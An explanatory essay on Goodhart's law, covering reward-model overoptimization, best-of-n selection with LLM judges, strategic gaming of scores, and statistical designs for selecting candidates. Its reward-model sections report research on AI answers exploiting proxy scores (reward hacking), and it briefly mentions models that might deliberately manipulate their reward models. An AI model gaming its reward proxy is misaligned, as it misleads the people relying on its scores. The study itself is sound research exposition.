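Suppose an answer from the original model has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x, and training makes 1% of the model's answers score above 1,000. Such answers average 1,500, so the mean score rises by about 15. The divergence is only about 0.15, less than that of best-of-two. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the mean again rises by about 15, but the divergence is 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so if the enormous scores are errors, quality has hardly changed. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above x is e⁻ˣ, either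 change would require a divergence of about 10, as much as best-of-60,000.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow.

For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, they prove that quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit. This is easiest to see when the tails are lighter than any exponential. The best model under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because error and quality are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. Average quality is the same as if the developers had rewarded V itself with the same β, and the errors only add to the divergence.

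### Measuring the tails

To see which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two openly available reward models. Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The scores a smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to random strings of text also roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

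They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

This suggests light tails but does not prove them. A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible strings. The researchers also inferred that the errors are light-tailed from the scores, instead of measuring the errors directly.

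If they are right, Gao's results need another explanation, because light-tailed errors unrelated to quality would not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are dependent, and that answers which exploit the proxy tend to have features the gold model scores low. They mention other possibilities, such as heavier-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones.

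### How much disagreement is safe

Developers of a reward model can usually estimate how often it disagrees with people about which of two answers is better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) works out what this disagreement rate guarantees. The paper measures success by the *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the same model, with ties counting as half.

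Let ε be the share of random pairs that the proxy orders wrongly. By the proxy's own ranking, the best of n answers beats a fresh random answer with probability n/(n + 1). Selection makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was before, so the proxy can be wrong in at most a share nε of the winner's comparisons. The true win rate is therefore at least

n/(n + 1) − nε.

With ε = 1%, this guarantee peaks at 81% when n = 9 and falls to 48% at n = 50, below the 50% of a random draw. Selection can actually do worse than a random draw if the mistakes are concentrated among the highest scores, as with the job applicants who had seen the test answers in advance.

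Sriraman and Block also prove that no other way of choosing among sampled answers by their proxy scores can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Earlier theory had found best-of-n inferior to more complicated methods, but it measured success by expected quality. Sriraman and Block consider the win rate more natural because people mostly compare answers rather than give them numerical scores. However, the win rate does not distinguish an answer that is slightly worse than average from one that is dangerous, so their result is less reassuring where bad answers do serious damage.

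The guarantee is also very pessimistic for proxies whose errors are spread evenly. The employer's test, with r = 0.5 and bell-curve errors, ranks one in three pairs of applicants in the wrong order. The formula gives her no useful guarantee at any n, even though she gains from every additional applicant.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

Another common check is the correlation between a proxy's scores and quality over a large collection of answers to different prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this correlation can be misleading. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given.

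Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected this difference. This raises the overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores, which was 0.47, but doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, of the overall correlation. A judge that couldn't rank answers to the same prompt at all could still have shown a correlation of about 0.41.

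Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are almost the same, as the normal model predicts: the top scorer's quality is on average r times as far above the mean as the best candidate's. So for best-of-n, the validity r has to be the correlation among candidates who compete for the same place. With only four answers per prompt, the experiment cannot show whether quality would fall at large n. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality.

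Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty of them, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. It achieved 61% of the possible gain from choosing between two answers when it compared them directly, and 21% when it marked each separately. With four answers and a fixed amount of computation, however, direct comparison did worse than separate marks.

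### Whether the fall still appears

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for the fall with an objective measure of quality, namely whether an answer is correct. They write the expected quality of best-of-n as

∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where Q(u) is the average quality of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking, and u runs from 0 to 1. The weights are those in the derivation of the KL divergence. Expected quality can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, that is, if answers higher in the ranking are sometimes worse than those below them.

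They first used public data with 32 answers per question. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on five tasks, giving 65 combinations of model and task. In 59 of these, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming task MBPP+. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen six percentage points by n = 32. Selecting with three other reward models lowered accuracy from the start. At n = 32, selection with Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B was 17 points less accurate than a random choice, and selection with Nemotron-340B was 8 points less accurate, despite its size.

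The Starling result supports the explanation that error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in a Starling model of the same size, yet here wrong programs were more likely than correct ones to score near the top. Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where limiting n would help. The spread of the top scores predicted this no better than chance. The rate at which the proxy ranked a correct answer above a wrong one predicted it very well, about as well as their own measure of accuracy at the top of the ranking. Dorner and colleagues proved that small samples can fail to reveal a defect at the top, but in this data an ordinary accuracy check was a good warning sign.

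In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear fall up to n = 256. When the researchers gave the Tulu-3 8B reward model the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by six points. But it did not clearly drop when they kept the usual format and only masked the question. The unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy more than the missing information did, which would fit extremal Goodhart.

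These results do not contradict Gao's. At n = 256, d is only 2.1, and the second invented proxy in the table above would still be improving. Several of the reward models were also much larger than Gao's largest proxy. With such models and modest pools, a fall seems to be the exception, but Gui and colleagues point out that results from one pool cannot rule out a fall at an n larger than that pool.

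Other recent work also uses a model as the standard of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and proposes a new formula for the curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their verdicts, and uses them in training instead of best-of-n. Larger reward models gave better results, even when they were larger than the model being trained, but accuracy on familiar data was not enough to predict which would work best. Reward models that reasoned before answering did better on fixed tests but usually gave worse results in training.

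In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that selecting from more candidate actions increasingly favours those with overoptimistic scores. The optimizer's curse alone would produce that pattern, even if the chosen actions were improving. None of these studies used human ratings to measure quality at large n, so it is still unknown how far quality would fall in people's judgment.

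## When candidates respond to the measure

People, unlike a language model's answers, may change once they know they will be scored. Applicants who know how the employer chooses can add to the error in their own scores, which can spoil a test even if none of its errors are heavy-tailed.

### Intervening on the score

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score by means other than improving quality, as when the employer sent all her applicants on a course in test technique. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a selector can intervene.

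Someone can weaken the link between a score and the quality it is meant to predict in three ways. They can change a cause that the two share. Suppose a school uses one test to predict results on another, and the results correlate partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher trains that skill until everyone has it, the correlation will fall because pupils no longer differ in that skill. They can also change a step between quality and score. Good workers may do well on an employer's test because they know the vocabulary of the trade, and if every applicant gets a glossary, the test no longer distinguishes those workers from the rest. Or they can change the score directly, as a teacher does by altering grades.

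The selector may have correctly understood the original relation between the measure and quality, but acting on it can change it. An engineer with an accurate map of wind speeds can still get less power than expected after filling the windiest valley with windmills, because the windmills slow the wind. Selection alone doesn't have this effect. An employer who picks applicants who already know the vocabulary still gets better workers than average. She loses that advantage only if she hands out glossaries, because applicants can then learn the vocabulary without becoming better workers.

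### Candidates with aims of their own

In adversarial Goodhart, people whose goals differ from the selector's break the link between the measure and quality. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form with *Campbell's law*, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. He wrote in 1976 that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort what it was meant to monitor. Another form is the *cobra effect*, in which the selector creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

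An adversary can do this without changing anybody's score. Suppose an agency supplies the employer's applicants, and half the people on its books have paid it a fee. The agency knows who does better on tests than at work, and it sends her only the paying clients who do better on tests and the non-paying ones who do worse. She sees the usual mixture of scores, but with a hundred applicants and r = 0.5, the top scorer is almost certain to be a paying client. Her hire will be worse on average than before if paying clients are worse than the others, but not if they are equally good.

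Causal and adversarial Goodhart overlap, since an applicant who buys practice papers raises his own score just as the employer's course raised everyone's. But only an adversary will look for a new method when the selector changes the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves out adversarial effects because its authors thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

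### A game of inflation

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyze what happens when candidates differ both in quality and in how easily they can inflate their scores. Suppose the employer must decide how much responsibility to give each new recruit and wants it to match the recruit's quality, V. She sets it at w times the test score plus a constant, so w is the weight she gives the test. To isolate the effect of inflation, suppose the test is otherwise perfect.

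A recruit can add b points to his score in ways that do not improve his work. This costs him b²/(2ag), where g is his own *gaming ability* and a measures how easy the test is for everyone to inflate. Each added point earns him w in responsibility, while the next point costs him b/(ag). He goes on adding points until the two are equal, at b = a × w × g. His score is therefore

U = V + a × w × g.

The error now contains the weight. If the employer doubles w, every recruit inflates twice as much.

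If all recruits had the same gaming ability, this would do no harm, because all scores would rise equally and she could subtract the difference. But she cannot subtract differences that she doesn't observe. A high score may come from a good recruit who hardly prepared or from a mediocre one with an expensive tutor, and more weight widens the gap between their preparations while leaving the gap in quality as it was. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the validity of the test is

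r = 1 / √(1 + k²w²), where k = a × SD(g) / SD(V).

The table shows the case k = 1. The third column is the slope of a regression of quality on score, which is the weight a statistician would recommend after seeing that year's data. The last column is the average squared difference between responsibility and quality, divided by the variance of quality, assuming the employer always corrects for average inflation.

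| Weight w | Validity r | Weight the data then support | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The mismatch is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term is there because responsibility varies only w times as much as quality. The second is there because recruits inflate by w × g and the employer multiplies this inflation by w again.

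A naive employer tries the test in a year when it does not count. She finds that scores match quality exactly, so she sets w = 1. The recruits respond, and the mismatch is as large as if she had ignored the test. The next year she re-estimates and lowers the weight to 0.5. Inflation falls, so the new data support a weight of 0.8, and the following year's data support 0.61. The swings get smaller until she settles at about 0.68, where the data support the weight she is already using. Frankel and Kartik call this a *fixed point*.

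### Committing to less weight

The best weight is about 0.59, below the fixed point of 0.68. At the fixed point, the employer makes the best possible use of the scores she has, so a slightly different weight adds little to the mismatch. If she lowers the weight by 0.05, using the scores less well adds about 0.010. But recruits also inflate their scores less, and the more informative scores reduce the mismatch by about 0.032.

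To get this benefit, she has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though her own data give a regression slope of 0.74. Every year a statistician could truthfully tell her that she is giving the test too little weight. If recruits expect her to raise it, they will inflate their scores accordingly, and she will end up back at a weight of 0.68. The advice is useful only to a selector who can commit to a rule and be believed.

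The regression slope already includes the shrinkage that corrects the optimizer's curse. Going below the slope also makes the error itself smaller.

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always positive and always below any positive fixed point. When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight is at most about 21% below the fixed point. In the example, re-estimating reduces the mismatch from 1.00 to 0.32, and committing to the best weight reduces it only slightly further, to 0.29. An employer who has never checked how her recruits responded should probably do that before committing to a weight.

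Commitment can help far more when the worst candidates are the best at inflating their scores. For example, sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case, k is just above ¼ and quality and gaming ability have an almost perfect negative correlation. The fixed point is then at a weight of about 4, where inflation cancels nearly all the differences in quality and the scores are almost useless. At a weight of 2, inflation halves those differences and the weight doubles them back to their original size, so the weighted scores match quality almost perfectly. The best weight in this case is above 1 but still well below the fixed point.

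A large search engine may be able to commit to giving a measure less weight than the data support, because websites adjust to its rules in particular. One college among hundreds usually cannot. If it underweights test scores, it admits weaker students than its rivals do, while applicants keep preparing for the other colleges' admissions rules. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that more competition between colleges may make admissions less accurate.

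Selectors can also harm each other by using the same score. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) find that higher stakes make people's actions more informative about their gaming ability and less informative about what they would have done anyway. They also find that showing those actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. For example, if landlords begin to check credit scores, borrowers have another reason to inflate them, and banks may learn less from the scores.

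A selector with several measures should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to inflate. In credit scoring, that could mean relying more on how long someone has had credit and less on how much of their limit they are using this month. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, and its exact numbers depend on linear rules and a selector who knows k, but the direction of the advice seems more robust. They also show that a version of it holds when everyone has the same gaming ability but the test has a maximum mark, so inflation bunches candidates at the top.

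### Raising the bar

Computer scientists study a similar game called *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending more than acceptance is worth to him.

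Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 200 books to every family. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family below it will buy enough books to qualify. If it sets the bar at 300, families who started with more than 100 books will buy any they still need, and families who started with fewer will not bother. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their parents have bought up to 200 books they had no use for.

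The same method works with many features if the costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that each combination of features has a cost, and switching to another combination costs only the difference between the two. Anyone who can reach one accepted combination can then reach any other with the same cost. Jury therefore loses nothing by ranking people on cost alone and setting a single threshold, higher than the one she really wants by the amount of cost that people will accept. Because she only has to find one number, the computation is fast, even if the true distinction between good and bad candidates is very hard to learn. But a feature that costs nothing to fake gets no weight, even if it used to predict quality well.

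In the book example, raising the bar completely undoes the gaming because all families pay the same price for books. If some families had a cheap supplier, a high bar would admit some of them who were below the line and keep out some families without that supplier who were above it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of difference in gaming ability causes the loss of information.

For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. This holds even if Jury knows the right answer for everyone in the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problems, P and PLS, are the same. These are worst-case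 results, and a particular school's problem may be much easier.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They used 15 features and roughly estimated how hard or expensive each would be for a spammer to change. A spammer can easily write a longer message, for example, but loses money by leaving out the web address he wants people to visit. They then simulated spammers who change their messages to get past the filter, and compared their classifier with a support vector machine, a standard method that does not account for gaming. Their classifier was more accurate even when there was only a little gaming and they had deliberately given it the wrong estimates. A hybrid of the two often did better still. Because the gaming was simulated, the experiment does not show how actual spammers would have responded.

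### Selection without intent

A measure can also lose its value without anybody trying to raise their score. This happens if some methods produce higher scores than others and people copy the methods of those who score well.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates this for scientific research, with the number of publications as the score. The model has 100 honest laboratories testing hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each lab has a *power* W, the probability that its methods give a positive result for a true hypothesis, and an *effort* e between 1 and 100. Its chance of a positive result for a false hypothesis is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). At the start, W = 0.8 and e = 75, which makes this chance 5%. Effort takes time, so the probability that a lab starts a new study in each period is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e, which is about 63% at the initial effort and 100% at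 the lowest.

In the basic version, labs can publish every positive result and no negative ones. At the end of each period, the model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one that has gained most from publishing founds a new lab, which inherits the founder's methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model 50 times for each setting, with a million periods in each run.

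When Smaldino and McElreath let power change but held effort fixed, labs evolved until every test came out positive. They call this case unrealistic, since no lab could get away with it. So they also held power at 0.8, as if journals enforced it, and let effort change. Effort then fell and false discoveries increased.

| | Initial effort (75) | Lowest effort (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per period | 0.63 | 1.00 |
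| Chance that a false hypothesis tests positive | 5% | 67% |
| Publications per period | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

A lab at the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as much. It even makes more true discoveries, 0.08 per period compared with 0.05, but readers cannot tell them from the false ones.

Here the error comes from the lab's methods. New labs inherit those methods, so each round of selection adds to the error of the last. When the breeder selected heavy chickens, the error from meals could not build up, because the chicks did not inherit their parents' meals.

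Smaldino and McElreath also let labs repeat each other's studies, and a lab lost a hundred times the value of a new finding when another lab failed to confirm its result. They report that this slows the decline in quality but does not stop it. A mistake in the original program made labs always repeat studies at the initial rate instead of the rate they had inherited. Smaldino and McElreath reported in a 2023 correction that fixing it leaves the conclusions unchanged. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, a later simulation study, reproduced the basic result, a decline in quality, before testing audits as a remedy.

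The decline may continue even if scientists care about the truth. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) examines this with a more general model, in which agents compete on a proxy but may also value the real goal. Valuing the goal limits how corrupt their practices become, but the system can stay locked into serving the proxy even when every agent knows and values the goal. The laboratories illustrate a possible reason, since a single lab that returned to careful work would publish about a ninth as much as its rivals, and they would soon replace it. The paper also concludes that there may be a best level of competition, which depends on the complexity of the system and on what the agents care about.

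### Sixty years of small samples

There is some evidence of the same process in real science. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, and it depends heavily on sample size. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychological studies had far too little power, and others repeated the warning for decades. If researchers had simply not known about the problem, power should have risen after these warnings.

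Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in social and behavioural science papers published between 1960 and 2011. Twenty-five came from two older surveys, and the other 19 came from papers that cited one of those surveys. The average power to detect a small effect, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, was 0.24 at the usual 5% false positive rate, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. The year of the review explained about 0.1% of the variation in power. The true figures may be lower, because the reviews covered only published papers, and studies that find nothing are harder to publish.

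(This does not contradict the rising power in the simulation. There, power refers to a lab's whole way of working, and a lab with small samples can still get plenty of positive results by trying many analyses.)

The demand for publications grew over part of this period. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation. New recruits had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" also became at least 2,500% more frequent in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

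These figures fit the theory but do not prove it. Power was already low in 1960 and did not rise afterward, but the data do not show that it fell as competition grew. Nobody compared fields that reward publication heavily with fields that do not. Power could also have stayed low because small samples cost less and many researchers misunderstand power, although Smaldino and McElreath point out that nearly all the common misunderstandings make positive results more likely. They call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive, which seems fair as a judgment of whether power failed to improve, but perhaps generous as a judgment of why.

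### When effort also raises quality

Preparing for a test can improve the skill being tested, as when someone who practises for a typing test becomes a faster typist. Whether a selector should want candidates to prepare depends on how much of the gain in scores reflects real improvement, and on which candidates can raise their scores most easily.

Suppose the employer chooses the top scorer from a hundred applicants, using a test that would measure quality perfectly if nobody prepared. Without preparation, the winner's expected quality would be 2.51 points above the original average, where a point is one standard deviation of original quality. Now suppose preparation raises scores by 3 points on average, and the gains have a standard deviation of 1 point and are unrelated to original quality. If a share z of every added point is a real improvement, the average applicant improves by 3z points,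 and the winner's expected lead over that applicant is 2.51 × (1 + z)/√2 points. Adding the two gives the winner's expected quality relative to the original average. It falls to 1.77 points if z = 0, as when applicants memorise old papers, and rises to 6.55 if z = 1.

The two outcomes break even at z ≈ 0.15, where the test is much worse at telling applicants apart than before, but the whole pool has improved enough to make up for it. Selection itself improves only if z is above 0.41. So the employer could hire better people than before even if her test has become less valid. This calculation ignores the applicants' time, which matters if most of them prepare for months and do not get the job.

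Preparation that does nothing to improve candidates need not harm the selector. Frankel and Kartik point out that if candidates differ only in quality, and better ones can raise their scores more easily, the better candidates will always stay ahead. The selector can then still infer each candidate's quality exactly, even though all the scores are inflated. Their warning applies when ease of inflation varies separately from quality, because some candidates have richer parents or fewer scruples.

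It also assumes that the selector has no use for gaming ability. A college might value a talent for studying to the test, because its courses also have tests. Frankel and Kartik let the selector value a mixture of gaming ability, with share κ, and original quality, with share 1 − κ. If the traits are uncorrelated and a = 1, the advice reverses when κ exceeds 0.38. Putting more weight on the score then makes it more informative about the mixture she wants, so she should set the weight above the fixed point. At a = 10, where scores are much easier to inflate, the threshold for κ rises to 0.73.

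A selector who values candidates' effort for its own sake also has reason to put more weight on the measure, like a school that sets exams mainly to make pupils study. A government deciding who qualifies for a benefit has reason to put less weight on it, because the time citizens spend meeting the criteria burdens the people the government wants to help.

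## More candidates or a better measure

A selector with a fixed budget can spend it on more candidates or on measuring each one better. In the normal model, the winner's expected quality is r × SD(V) × m(n), so we can calculate how many more candidates would raise it as much as a given improvement in measurement.

The employer with a thousand applicants and a test of validity 0.5 hires someone who is on average 1.62 standard deviations better than the typical applicant. She could raise this to 1.93 by testing ten thousand people, or to 1.94 by keeping the thousand and using a test of validity 0.6. The table shows the increase in validity that matches a tenfold increase in applicants at other pool sizes.

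| Applicants | Gain multiplied by | Same as raising validity from 0.5 to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.14 | 0.57 |

The multiplier in the middle column is the same for every test, so a selector who goes from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates gets 19% more whatever the test's validity. That is equivalent to adding about 0.15 to a validity of 0.8, or about 0.04 to a validity of 0.2. The worse the test, the smaller the increase in validity needed to match the benefit of ten times as many candidates.

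### Dividing a thousand measurements

Often the simplest way to get a better measure is to measure again. If the errors of separate measurements are independent, averaging k of them divides the error variance by k, and the validity of the average is

r_k = √(k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²)).

At r = 0.5, the error variance is three times the variance of quality. Ten measurements reduce it to 0.3 times, which raises the validity to 1/√1.3, or 0.88.

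Suppose the employer can afford a thousand tests in all.

| Tests per applicant | Applicants | Validity of the average | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.63 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.79 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.93 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.97 | 1.81 |

She does best with about eight tests each, but any number from five to fifteen gets within 3% of the best result. If she tested each person only once, she would need more than 100,000 people to match the result of testing 100 people ten times each.

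The best split depends on how good a single test is. With a validity of 0.2, she should give about 35 tests to each of fewer than thirty applicants, which yields 1.56 instead of 0.65. Above a validity of about 0.87, she should test everyone once, because a second test gains less than halving the pool loses. If recruiting each applicant also costs as much as ten tests, she should spend the thousand units on about 45 applicants with a dozen tests each.

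### Error that comes back

All of this assumes that the errors on different tests are independent. But someone with a knack for written tests will score above their ability on every one. If a share c of the error variance repeats in this way, averaging reduces only the rest, and the error variance of the average of k tests is c + (1 − c)/k times that of a single test.

If half the employer's error variance repeats whenever she retests a candidate, then even with unlimited testing, error still has 1.5 times the variance of quality, and validity cannot exceed 1/√2.5, or about 0.63. This greatly reduces what she can gain from her thousand tests. Her best option is to test fewer candidates two or three times each, for an expected quality of 1.68, hardly more than the 1.62 from testing everyone once. Ten tests each would lower it to 1.54.

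She could easily miss this, because an error that repeats makes a test look dependable. In this example, if she averaged ten tests per person and later repeated all ten, the two averages would correlate at 0.94 with each other, but each would correlate at only 0.61 with quality. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, draw the same distinction for the laboratory models that drug companies use to predict how a compound will act in patients. Such a model can respond strongly and consistently to something irrelevant to patients. A larger sample makes its results more reliable, meaning more consistent on repetition, but not more valid.

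The remedy is to add a different kind of measurement, whose errors have other causes. When proxies have independent errors and the selector weights their scores optimally, their values of r²/(1 − r²) add up, where r is a proxy's validity. The employer's test, with a validity of 0.50, contributes 1/3. If half its error repeats, a second sitting raises the combined validity to 0.55. Adding a different test with unrelated errors achieves the same increase if that test's validity is only 0.32, and raises the combined validity to 0.63 if its validity is 0.50.

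Adding a measure can also make selection worse. Suppose a second test has a validity of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first. If the employer keeps the top tenth on the first test, their expected quality is 0.88. If she also requires them to be in the top tenth on the second, it drops to 0.73. Among people with equal scores on the first test, a high score on the second predicts lower quality, because it suggests that skill at taking tests produced both scores. The optimal formula gives the second score a negative weight, which raises the validity to 0.60, whereas a plain average of the two scores lowers it to 0.37.

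Scannell and Bosley found this effect in their simulations of drug screening and concluded that agreement with an established laboratory model doesn't show that a new one is valid. They recommend adding models that look relevant to patients but correlate weakly with the models already in use. If a compound has to pass every screen, the company then has to start with more compounds, because few do well on several unrelated tests.

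### Testing in stages

The employer can screen a large pool with only a few tests each and save most of her budget for further tests on the people who might win. Breeders and drug companies routinely select in stages this way, and the statistician William Cochran analysed the method in a 1951 paper.

Suppose her errors are independent again. She tests 500 applicants once, shortlists the top 50, tests each of these ten more times, and hires the person with the best average over all eleven tests. This also takes 1,000 tests, but the expected quality of her hire is about 2.6, compared with 2.2 for the best one-stage plan. To do as well in one stage, she would need about 4,000 tests, ten for each of about 400 applicants. Screening saves so many tests because a single test, although poor at finding the best applicant, is good enough to rule out most of those who have little chance.

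The new tests' errors have to be independent of the screening test's. The 50 people on the shortlist scored 3.5 on average, but only about 0.9 of that is quality. The rest is luck, which on average doesn't carry over to an independent test. If half the error repeats at every sitting, the same plan yields only about 1.9.

In the normal model, the employer should count the first score as one eleventh of a person's average, like any other score, even though she used it to draw up the shortlist. Once she has all eleven scores, she learns nothing more about the person from the fact that the first was high enough for the shortlist.

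A second stage can also prevent the fall in quality that a few wild errors cause. With the exhausted examiner, who badly mismarked one paper in a hundred, the top scorer of a thousand had an expected quality of only 0.24. If the employer has the top twenty papers marked again, with the same 1% chance of getting the exhausted examiner, and hires whoever does best on the second marking, the expected quality rises to about 2.4. This works because the same candidate is very unlikely to be badly mismarked twice.

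Adding more stages does not make up for a poor measure, however. Scannell and Bosley compared screens that each pass the top-scoring tenth of compounds, when the company wants the tenth that are truly best. One screen with a validity of 0.9 needs 14 compounds for each good one it finds. Two successive screens with validities of 0.7 need 33, and three with validities of 0.6 need 70. The single screen also lets through a smaller share of bad compounds.

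### A head start for the early leader

A selector who only learns who did better can't average all the scores. For example, a law firm may know which of two junior lawyers did better in each of their first two years, but not by how much. If it promotes whoever did better in the second year, it ignores the first year's result.

Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022) study this case in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*. In their model, performance in each period is ability plus chance, and the organisation may give the first winner a head start in the second period, such as a better mentor. If the organisation knew the margin of the first win and ability mattered equally in both periods, the best head start would equal that margin, because the person with the higher total would then win. When it knows only the ranking, the best head start is a kind of average margin. If chance follows a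 bell curve and differences in ability are very small, the best head start is 0.8 standard deviations of the difference in chance between the two performances.

Drugov and colleagues prove that the best head start does not vanish as chance comes to dominate. Both results then provide almost no information about ability, but the weight the first deserves depends on how informative it is relative to the second. The best head start is the one that would leave the organisation indifferent between the two people if the second period ended in a draw.

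The head start helps only slightly when chance dominates. If the abler lawyer wins a single year 55% of the time, promoting the second year's winner picks her 55% of the time. The head start raises this to about 56.5%, and knowing the margins would raise it to 57.1%. A later version of the work, *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2024), presents this as a justification for fast-track careers, even though they prolong the effects of early luck. It also finds that people's choices of effort prolong these effects further.

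### A well-informed judge with favourites

A manager who interviews the applicants is another source of information. She may notice things that no test measures, but she may also favour people she likes. The firm can let her decide, hire by the test instead, or choose something in between.

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) studies how a firm should regulate a manager's choices when it will hire a fixed share of a large number of applicants. Both see the test results, but the manager also has private impressions, and she chooses people by quality plus her own bias. The firm cannot check her impressions or pay her according to how the recruits turn out, so it can only set a rule about whom she may accept. If quality, both kinds of information and the biases all follow bell curves, the best rule lets her hire any group whose average test result is high enough.

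For example, suppose the test and the manager's impression both have a validity of 0.5, with independent errors, and the firm hires one applicant in ten. If the manager had no favourites, her choices would have a validity of 0.63. But if her liking for people is unrelated to their quality and has about half the spread of quality (0.49 standard deviations), full discretion has a validity of only 0.50, the same as the test alone. Under either policy, the recruits average 0.88 standard deviations above the average applicant in quality.

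Without a requirement from the firm, the manager would hire people whose test results average 1.10 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring strictly by the test would raise that average to 1.76. If the firm requires an average of 1.58, the recruits' expected quality rises to 0.97. The manager can still hire someone with a poor result, but she has to offset it with high scorers, so she reserves such exceptions for people she feels strongly about. In effect, she gives the test three times the weight she otherwise would.

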